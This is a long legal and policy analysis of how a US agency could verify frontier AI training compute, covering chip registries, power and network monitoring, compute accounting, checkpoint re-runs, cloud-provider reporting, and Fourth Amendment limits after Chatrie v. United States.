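Unlimited officer discretion is one of the most common faults in inspection laws. Under the Los Angeles ordinance, police could have searched the same hotel ten times a day for three months without finding anything, and the owner could not have refused without risking arrest. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, an advocacy group's account, reports that New York lost the use of its cannabis inspection rules because they gave officers too much discretion.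 An AI statute can avoid this by setting a normal number of visits a year, publishing the criteria for choosing sites, and requiring a written reason for any extra visit.

Laws also fail when they do not define their scope. A power to collect "any information relevant to AI safety" could cover a product plan or a complaint about a manager, and it gives a judge no standard for reviewing a demand. New York's rental ordinance listed its data precisely but set no end date and did little to restrict sharing with other agencies. An AI statute should name the records, sites and period covered, and any standing reporting requirement should expire after a set time unless Congress or the agency renews it.

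The third error is leaving out pre-compliance review, often because the drafters fear delay. The Kansas kennel law requires owners to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit rejected the claim that this deadline violated the owners' right to travel, but 30 minutes is hardly enough time to reach a lawyer and get a ruling from a judge. An AI statute could give a company three working days to object to a demand for records and suspend penalties until a judge rules. To protect the evidence in the meantime, it could require the company to preserve its logs from the moment it receives the demand. For entry, where three days' notice would defeat the purpose, the statute could direct the agency to seek a warrant from a magistrate judge immediately after a refusal, or before the visit if it has reason to expect a refusal.

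## Verifying how compute is used

A warrant can let inspectors into the halls that hold the 100,000 chips, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that they would need an array of tools to learn anything about the computations. Workload verification means using such tools to check that computing jobs match what the operator declared. Each tool also needs its own legal authority. For example, a reporting rule can require an operator to submit a spreadsheet, but it does not let an agency install a sensor in a server.

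### What an inspector has to establish

The most detailed public study of the problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 18 experts, and the paper has not gone through formal peer review. Their scheme starts with declarations. Anyone who owns or uses thousands of high-end chips tells the inspectors, in confidence, which chips it has and what it runs on them. The inspectors then have to establish four things:

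- the declared jobs took place as declared
- those jobs complied with the rules, for instance because the model passed a required test
- the known data centres did no other large jobs
- nobody has a large stock of chips that the inspectors don't know about.

Baker and colleagues adapted this structure from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They point out that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a company could use a single gap to hide a run. The agency in the example already knows about the building, so it mainly needs to find out whether the site ran a large job that the developer didn't report.

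Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. In July 2025 they judged that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They thought determined states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had solved a long list of open problems.

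That verdict is too harsh for a federal agency's domestic inspections. Baker and colleagues planned for a rival government whose chip designers, factories and cloud companies might all help to deceive foreign inspectors. An agency that checks one American developer can usually trust the chip maker's specifications. It can compare the developer's records with those of the landlord and the electricity company, and it can ask prosecutors to charge an employee who lies. Baker and colleagues say that an inspector who trusts the chips' built-in performance counters does not need outside sensors to estimate how much work the chips did.

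### Turning a threshold into chips and days

Laws define large training runs by the number of operations, whereas inspectors see chips and dates. The conversion is simple:

days = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

In the example, 100,000 chips at about 10^15 operations a second have a combined peak of 10^20. If the run achieves 35% of that, it completes 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 33 days. The table assumes the same chip and 35% rate for smaller groups of chips. It includes 10^25 operations because the EU's AI Act uses that figure as a marker for the most powerful models.

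| Chips working on the run | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 5,000 | 66 days | 22 months |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days |

The share of peak performance that chips achieve is the least certain number in the formula. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the quality of the software, and that training runs commonly achieve about 50%. The run in the example would take 23 days at 50% and 58 days at 20%. With newer chips rated at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, it would take 13 days at 35%.

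The agency can also use the formula to estimate how precise a check has to be. If its methods can account for 95% of the site's work, 5% could go undeclared. At 35% of peak, the site can complete about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 5% of that is 5.5 × 10^25. This is a little over half of the 10^26 threshold and more than twice outside estimates of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. An undeclared run would need about 9% of the site for a whole year to reach 10^26.

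A 5% margin therefore looks tolerable for a 10^26 rule at this site, but only narrowly. With the newer chips, the same 5% would exceed the limit, reaching 1.4 × 10^26 in a year. The margin is far too large for a 10^25 rule, because the undeclared share would pass that limit in 66 days. To enforce that rule, the agency would have to account for more than 99% of the year's work, and no method now available comes close. A law that sets a tolerance should apply it to each week or month as well as to the year, because 5% of a year's capacity is equivalent to using the entire site for 18 days.

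### Counting and locating the chips

A chip registry is the usual proposal for finding out how many chips exist and who owns them. The chip maker would report each sale, owners would report transfers and disposals, and inspectors would check samples. Baker and colleagues describe a chain of custody that follows chips from the factory to their destruction and could exempt people who own only a few. They expect difficulty registering the millions of chips already sold, whose owners and locations someone would have to trace.

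Sampling makes the physical check manageable. If 1% of the 100,000 declared chips were missing from the building, inspectors who looked for 300 serial numbers chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 5% were missing, about 60 serial numbers would be enough. The government would need legal authority to require periodic reports from manufacturers and owners and to enter buildings for spot checks. Each count takes only one visit, so a registry intrudes only modestly on Fourth Amendment interests.

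The United States has no such registry for domestic chips. Its closest equivalent is a reporting requirement for some exports. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments each month. The department could learn from those reports what was shipped to an American company's site in Malaysia, but the reports would not cover the company's sites in the United States.

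Location checks show roughly where a chip is after its sale. Generally, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip over optical fibre takes one millisecond, the chip is no more than about 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same suburb.

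Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on more than 100,000 chips and can confirm a chip's identity, location and operating status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. But the software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not said what happens to customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

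A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026 and that the Senate's defense authorization bill included a companion version. The act would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. To collect the same data on domestic chips, an agency would need a statute requiring operators to keep the location feature on and send the results to the government, which would amount to a continuous but very narrow feed.

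None of this detects undeclared data centres. Satellite images, building permits, suppliers' records and financial audits can help, but Baker and colleagues count them as supplements because each would miss some sites. An agency can use public sources without special powers but needs compulsory process to obtain suppliers' records.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Electricity use is the easiest thing to measure from outside. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, at about 700 watts each, draws about 70 megawatts when busy, before cooling. Utilities commonly record a large customer's demand at short intervals, so the agency could subpoena those records and learn, without a visit, that the site ran near full power for 33 days. Power use also tends to follow different patterns in training and in serving customers, because customers' demand rises and falls during the day.

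Estimating the number of operations from power use is much harder. An inspector would have to know how many operations the chips perform per watt, and that figure changes with the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues mention that the throughput of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. An undeclared 5% of the example site would draw about 3.5 megawatts, which an inspector reading a whole-building meter could easily mistake for extra cooling during a warm week. A few standard meters can cover a building, but measuring every chip precisely may require changes to the server design.

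The government needs only a subpoena to get utility records, but reading the site's own meters requires entry. Putting sensors on racks or servers requires legal authority to install equipment and collect its readings, remotely or on visits. Existing statutes barely address this. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act refers to reports, records and inspection, but it would be a strained reading of "inspect" to include leaving a device in place after the inspector leaves. Government lawyers could point to the words "or otherwise" in the same section, but a court asked to approve a permanent sensor would probably want clearer authority from Congress.

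Network traffic reveals more than power use does because the thousands of chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. If inspectors could record everything the servers sent each other, using network taps that copy data as it passes, they could in principle reconstruct what the servers did. But there is too much traffic to store it all. Baker and colleagues put the traffic of a single server link at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. With eight chips to a server, the example site would have 12,500 servers and produce over 100 million terabytes a day.

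So inspectors would have to keep random samples or fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from data that changes completely if anyone alters the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a device at the edge of the cluster hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the inspectors store only the hashes. Later they pick a hash and ask the operator to show, by repeating the work, that it holds a matching record. If the operator can do this often enough, the inspectors gain confidence that the cluster had no time for anything else.

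The paper largely does not cover how to design the repeat computation, and Baker and colleagues say that no one has yet solved how to use tapped traffic to prove that only the declared program ran. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the machine to fit them. Inspectors cannot use encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys.

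Taps require the broadest legal access of any method here: entry to install them, the right to keep them in place, and a continuous feed or regular collection of what they record. On machines that answer customers' questions, they would also copy customers' data, which raises separate privacy and interception problems. A statute that limited taps to clusters the operator had declared for training would avoid many of these problems.

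### Logs and compute accounting

The cheapest way to look for undeclared computing jobs is compute accounting. Inspectors subtract the chip-hours that declared jobs used from the total the site could supply, then ask about the remainder. The example site supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day. A run of 10^26 operations at 35% of peak uses about 79 million chip-hours.

An inspector who doubts the log can compare it with the declared workload. If the developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the inspector can estimate that the job needed about 40 million chip-hours at 35% of the chips' peak performance. If the log shows 79 million, about half the chip-hours are unexplained. The developer may answer that its software was inefficient and reached only 17.5% of peak. That may well be true, and the inspector cannot tell from the log alone. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors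 to estimate the best efficiency a job could achieve on its hardware, and to help honest operators reach it. They accept that large margins of error will remain.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public version of these accounts. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, recording the GPU-hours, type of chip, user, model and kind of work for each. It would publish the share of its compute used for research that makes models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% without a slowdown to 20% with one, while serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to game it. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

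An error of 6% of the example site's yearly capacity would be 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so the proposers' best case is close to the largest error a 10^26 rule can tolerate at a site of this size. The proposers made this estimate themselves and published it only in November, and nobody appears to have tested it against a real company's records. The approach appeals because it needs only familiar legal tools. A periodic report supplies the totals, a record-keeping duty preserves the logs, and a subpoena obtains the entries behind a suspicious total. But auditors who want to trace an entry back to the machine that created it would need to enter the site, or have access to the live system with a right to read it.

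### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check whether a declared job really happened by repeating part of it. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them with the data and code the developer says it used, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For a model in service, the inspector reruns a random selection of past requests and compares the new answers with the original ones.

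A small random sample can be enough to detect false declarations. If 5% of the declared segments were false, and a re-run always exposed a false one, re-running 59 random segments would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The computing time needed depends on the length of the segments. If the 33-day run were split into ten-minute segments, re-running 59 of them would occupy the whole site for almost ten hours. A separate cluster of 1,000 chips would need 41 days, assuming it could hold the model and ran as efficiently. One-minute segments would cut that to four days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

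Re-running a declared program has to show both that it gives the claimed result and that nobody could practically have produced that result another way. The second is harder to show, and the published tests for it rest on limited experiments. Chips also introduce small random differences, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. Baker and colleagues think that operators can control these differences with little overhead when a model is answering requests, and that in some training experiments the differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

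One of the stronger tests checks that the developer trained on its data in a random order it couldn't choose. The test does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it trains, a method developers now use a lot. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggested starting with checks on models in service and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That order makes sense for a regulator too, although it would not help the agency in the example, which is looking for a training run.

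Re-running also cannot catch a run that is missing from the developer's list, because inspectors choose their samples from that list. Technical progress will not remove this limit, so re-running has to be used alongside compute accounting, which looks for compute time not accounted for by the listed runs.

This kind of check also requires access to the model's weights, code and data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that the inspectors supply and operate inside a room the developer guards. Data can enter the cluster freely, but little more than a verdict can leave it. Developers must be legally required to keep checkpoints, and the agency needs compulsory process to obtain them and an express power to run tests. A power to inspect records might let officials read a file of code, but it is much less certain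 that it lets them run the code.

### Showing that the chips had no room for other work

Another approach is to show that a cluster was too full or too busy to do anything undeclared. In one version, a device sends the cluster enough random data to fill its memory and then requests it back. If the cluster returns the data intact, that memory could not have held another model at the same moment. A server with eight chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has 640 gigabytes in total, so a link of 100 gigabytes a second would fill it in under seven seconds. Baker and colleagues raise this only as a possible extra use for network taps, which could confirm that most of a cluster's memory held certain data at a given time.

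That check covers only the time during which it runs. To cover a whole month, inspectors need a record of activity. The fingerprinting scheme described above is meant to provide one by showing that the declared work used up all the available time. Like compute accounting, it depends on knowing how fast the chips could have done the work.

A right of entry would not authorize a memory test, because officials would be ordering a company to stop what it is doing and run their program on machines that may be earning money. The statute would have to empower inspectors to order tests, limit how long and how often tests may interrupt the site, and specify who pays for lost time and damage. For a record covering a longer period, the agency would also need installed equipment and a continuous feed.

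### Features built into the chips

Chips could also keep the records themselves, using two security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware and signs a statement of what it ran, so an outsider can trust the result without seeing the data. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, and the Oxford group says it works today on a limited scale for less sensitive computations. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools.

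With both features in place, each job could leave a workload certificate, a signed record of the code, data and model involved, which would be more detailed than anything an outside sensor could collect. Baker and colleagues are wary because the chips that companies already own may not be secure enough to provide reliable evidence of how their owners use them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and engineers often cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues estimate that outside sensors would take millions of devices if every data-centre chip had its own, and far fewer if one sensor covered a rack.

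The agency could use certificates without entering the building, but it would need a law requiring operators to keep the features on and to report the certificates, on a schedule or continuously. If today's chips proved inadequate, the law would also have to set requirements for chip makers, and a power to investigate AI developers does not include a power to regulate chip design.

Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that refuse to run jobs that break the rules. These chips would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and each large job would in effect need permission from whoever held the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal. A legislature that wanted this system would have to authorise it explicitly as a form of licensing, because no power to collect information would cover it.

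### Asking the people who run the machines

Large training projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. To hide a large run, a developer would need many of these people, and the technicians who maintain the data center, to stay silent or not know about it.

A government could therefore begin whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner than any other part of verification. They work best when staff can compare what they know with what the company declared, because an engineer may not realise that a job she worked on is missing from a report she has never seen. An inspection law would need to provide the right to private interviews that workplace inspectors already have, protect staff against retaliation, and permit them to discuss confidential work with inspectors.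 These methods depend on how many people know about undeclared work and how loyal they are to the company, which nobody can measure in advance. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to be involved as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### The July 2026 letter and the state of the tools

Verification gained political support in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not ask any company to slow down at that point. OpenAI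 and Anthropic later endorsed the message as companies (AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*).

The letter asked for tools and did not mention a right of inspection, but much of the work would serve both purposes. Companies that might slow down together need proof that their rivals are slowing down too, and a regulator needs the same kind of proof about a company it suspects. The signatures could also matter in court, because a developer whose chief executive has publicly asked for verification tools would find it awkward to argue that checking compute serves no substantial government interest. The developer could still object to a particular method.

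*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm in the field, reports that research on such tools is already under way. The firm wants many more teams to build reference designs for checking specific claims, and compares the task with nuclear verification, which scientists, engineers, diplomats and funders developed together. Amodo also describes a red team, a group that tries to break the system, with authority over the test plan and a commitment to publish negative results. A regulator could rely on such results more than on the developers' own reports.

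In May, two research non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss these methods (summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). But David (in Somerville) (2026) concluded on 1 December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He describes himself as a non-expert and says AI wrote part of the text. His conclusion matches what Baker and colleagues found 17 months earlier.

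This is a reason to write the law around what inspectors need to establish and let the agency approve particular devices later, after independent tests. Requiring network taps now would order companies to install something that barely exists, but a statute that provided only for reports and entry would leave the agency unable to use taps if they turn out to work. It would be better to give the agency an express power, with conditions attached, to install equipment once it has passed the tests and been approved.

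### What the agency could establish in the example

The agency could do much of the verification with existing tools by comparing records. Suppose it obtains four months of job logs and the utility's power data, and its inspectors count a sample of the chips and confirm that 100,000 are there. Over 120 days, those chips could supply 288 million chip-hours, and the developer's declared jobs account for 188 million.

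The missing 100 million chip-hours are enough for a run of 10^26 operations, which needs about 79 million, even after the agency allows 14 million for a 5% error in its accounts. The gap does not prove that such a run took place, because idle machines, repairs and failed jobs also use up chip-hours. If power data show that the site drew close to its full load throughout the period, the chips were busy, and the developer has to explain what they were doing. If the load fell by a third for weeks at a time, much of the gap may be idle time.

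The logs should then show whether the busy hours belonged to one large job or to thousands of small ones. If one job used most of those hours, the agency can demand its checkpoints and code. Re-running a few segments would show whether the job trained a model, as the agency suspects, or did something else, such as generating data for an older model. To re-run them, the agency would need the power to run tests, and it would have to act before the developer's routine deletion removed the checkpoints.

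## Monitoring compute through cloud providers

Frontier developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud providers, so the evidence about a training run is split between two companies. The provider owns the chips, bills for their use, and operates the data center. The developer chooses what runs on the chips and may hold the only encryption keys to its data. An agency that questions the provider gets information about the developer's compute use from a source other than the developer.

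### Proposals to identify large customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, watch for suspicious payments and report them. Know-your-customer proposals for AI would give cloud providers similar duties when customers rent a large number of chips. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out such a scheme in 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the idea that year. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to ask for the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill.

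The main federal attempt is the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule combined instructions from two presidents. In January 2021 President Trump told the department to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers for their attacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told it to also require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

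Providers would also have had to police the foreign companies that resell their services. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller if it knew or should have known that the reseller had not fixed problems the provider had pointed out. The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", such as a ban on customers from a particular country (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*).

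Under the AI part of the draft, a provider that knew a foreign person was using its machines for a qualifying training run would have had to report the run, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment source, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. A run qualified only if the model met technical criteria and had capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as denial-of-service attacks or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The draft did not explain how a provider would discover those capabilities.

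Commenters disagreed about the rule. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about its effects on privacy and national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, accepted the goal but predicted that the methods would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but asked the department to delay the AI reporting requirement until allied countries adopted matching rules. Their caution makes sense because a foreign customer could avoid the reports by renting chips from a provider in a country that did not require them.

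The department appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, so the proposal binds nobody. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had told the department to require the AI reports, but he left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks. The department could still finalize the identity-check rules, but the comment period closed more than two years ago, so a court might expect it to ask for comments again. It would probably need a new presidential order to require the AI reports.

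Even a final rule would not have helped the agency in the example, because the company it suspects is American. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act works better for domestic customers because it covers "any person," which includes a cloud provider.

### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

A customer who objects to such reports under the Fourth Amendment faces the third-party doctrine, a rule from two Supreme Court cases that information handed to another party often loses constitutional protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's copies of his checks and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and took the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home telephone, which the Court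 distinguished from the contents of his calls.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the government's access to records held by third parties. Investigators had ordered a wireless carrier to turn over seven days of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because the records were far more revealing than checks or dialed numbers, and because people do not truly "share" records produced by a phone they need to take part in modern life. The Court added that the government could still subpoena most business records.

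The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating an armed robbery in Virginia obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. Six justices disagreed, and Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, compared the records with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

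*Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, but the justices disagreed about how much of the doctrine survives. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. He would have treated the records as Chatrie's property in Google's care. Justice Alito warned in dissent of "seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law. State courts had been applying the older cases to digital records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

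### How the cases apply to a cloud customer's records

The reasoning in *Carpenter* applies poorly to frontier developers. Carrying a cell phone is an unavoidable part of daily life, but a company that rents 100,000 chips does so by choice, under a contract that lawyers on both sides negotiate. A company's working hours also reveal less about anyone's private life than a person's movements do, and the Court remarked in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

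Kagan's comparison with emails and documents helps the developer more. The developer's code, training data and model weights are its own papers, stored on someone else's machines. The provider is in a similar position to the landlord in *Chapman*, who could not validly consent to a police search of his tenant's house.

| Record held by the provider | Closest precedent | Customer's Fourth Amendment claim |
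|---|---|---|
| Name, contract and payment details | *Miller*, on bank records | Very weak |
| Number of chips rented, dates and total chip-hours | *Smith*, on dialed numbers | Weak |
| Frequent readings of power use or network traffic | *Naperville*, on household electricity meters | Unsettled |
| Code, training data and weights | *Chatrie*, on documents stored with Google | Strong, especially if the customer encrypted them |

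Lu expects usage logs to fall outside the Fourth Amendment along with billing records, because providers keep both for ordinary business reasons. That seems right for total usage, but less certain for frequent readings, which can show what a customer is doing. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a city's collection of homes' electricity readings every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. A data centre has less protection than a home, but detailed traffic readings could expose how a developer trains its models and how fast its research is moving.

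In his dissent, Alito pointed out that Google had handed over only a spreadsheet of historical facts drawn from Chatrie's files, rather than the files themselves, and argued that nobody owns the facts of his own movements. That argument failed for location data, but the government could make it more persuasively for a compute total, which a provider can calculate from its own invoices without opening anything that belongs to the customer.

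### Lu's argument against opening encrypted workloads

Lu starts from the 2024 draft's requirement that providers judge what a model can do. A provider can count chips, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size without examining the data or the model. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all offer confidential computing and encryption with customer-controlled keys, which are designed to keep the provider from seeing customers' data. Microsoft states that it builds no backdoors (hidden ways around encryption) and gives no government its encryption keys. A duty to examine workloads could therefore force providers to build a way around these protections.

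The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so Lu next asks when a provider becomes its agent. Courts have faced this question in cases about child abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report any they find but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), unrelated to the bank case, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law had compelled the scan. In another case, Facebook avoided that status by stating that it had its own business reasons for searching.

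A provider that reports a training run it already knows about would probably be in the same position. But there is no public evidence that the major providers now examine how their customers train models, so if they began after Congress ordered them to, they could hardly claim a business reason. *Chatrie*, which was decided after Lu's note, gives this argument some support. Gorsuch wrote that the government conducted a search when it made Google "rummage through" Chatrie's data, but he wrote only for himself.

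Two federal appeals courts have held that when a provider's software flags a file and no employee looks at it, officials who open the file go beyond the private search and normally need a warrant. Two others have disagreed. An agency that received automated alerts about suspicious AI training runs could therefore need a warrant for the underlying data in some parts of the country but not in others.

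Lu then argues that encryption gives customers a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as a lock on a briefcase does. Law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the government from translating what it lawfully holds. Supporters of Lu's view respond that outsiders can learn a language but cannot practically guess a modern key. The providers' terms of service might still defeat the expectation of privacy, because some courts treat accepting broad terms as consent to a search. But the major providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and give no notice of monitoring for the police.

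Her First Amendment argument distinguishes facts from opinions. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. A requirement to report that a customer used a certain number of chips for 30 days should meet that test. But whether the customer's model might help attackers is a contestable judgement, and a court could demand a much stronger justification for requiring a report on it. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech.

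Lu's most ambitious claim is that an order to write decryption software also compels speech. Courts have recognised since the 1990s that computer code can express ideas. She argues that cloud providers' encryption expresses a public commitment to privacy, so a government that makes them break it forces them to contradict themselves. Such an order would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test, because few customers train dangerous models and those who do could add their own encryption.

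The same dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to get past the security on an iPhone used by a mass shooter. Apple argued that the order would compel speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone before any court settled the question. Lu thinks a mandate on cloud providers would be harder to defend because it would affect every customer rather than one phone in a criminal investigation.

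### How strong the argument is

The speech claim is the weakest part of Lu's argument. Regulators often require companies to write particular software, and since 1994 Congress has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can wiretap them. If a company's advertising could turn such rules into compelled speech, a bank that promised its customers secrecy could refuse to report their cash deposits. A developer or provider would do better to argue that Congress never authorised the order. Reading the inspection power in section 705 as a power to make a company build a decryption tool would be a stretch. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock a different iPhone because he found no such power in the statute the government cited.

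Lu's Fourth Amendment argument is stronger but incomplete. Compelled inspection of an encrypted workload is probably a search, and *Chatrie* makes that more likely. But the Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches, and Lu does not consider administrative warrants, which do not require probable cause of a crime. A statute that required a warrant for each encrypted workload could avoid much of her objection.

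Her objection also applies only if the government bypasses the customer. A developer has its own encryption keys, so an agency with the right statutory power can subpoena the developer's logs and code directly, under the lenient test for business records, without anyone having to build a backdoor. But the developer would then know about the inquiry and might delete evidence before responding.

### Reporting only totals

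Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of compute and to transaction records. This would avoid most of her objections, since providers already have this information and would not need to form opinions or open customers' files. She accepts that regulators would learn less from such reports.

A provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation a customer could have done. For the 100,000 chips in the example, that maximum passes 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, although a real run at 35% of peak speed would need about 33. A rule based on the maximum would give early warning, but it would also apply to customers who used the chips only to run a chatbot.

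A customer could avoid the rule by dividing its work among several providers, though training one model across distant sites is harder. A lower threshold would reveal smaller pieces of the work but reduce other customers' privacy. If providers reported every ceiling above 10^25 operations, they would include anyone who rented 1,000 chips for about four months. The agency would also have to combine reports from all providers to notice that three moderate-sized customers were the same company.

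### Keeping the customer's data hidden

Other designs would let a regulator learn one fact about a workload without seeing the rest. For instance, a workload certificate, the signed record that a chip could produce for each job, could state only the job's size. The customer's data would stay encrypted, and providers would not have to spy on their customers. Lu expects courts to find such systems less burdensome.

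Extracting even a one-word answer from inside an encrypted workload could still be a Fourth Amendment search, though it would be much easier to defend as a reasonable one. The government's closest precedent for arguing otherwise is *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search because it could reveal only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. Training a large model is legal, so a signal about its size reveals lawful activity. The majority in *Chatrie* also repeated the rule that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on the quantity or quality of the information taken.

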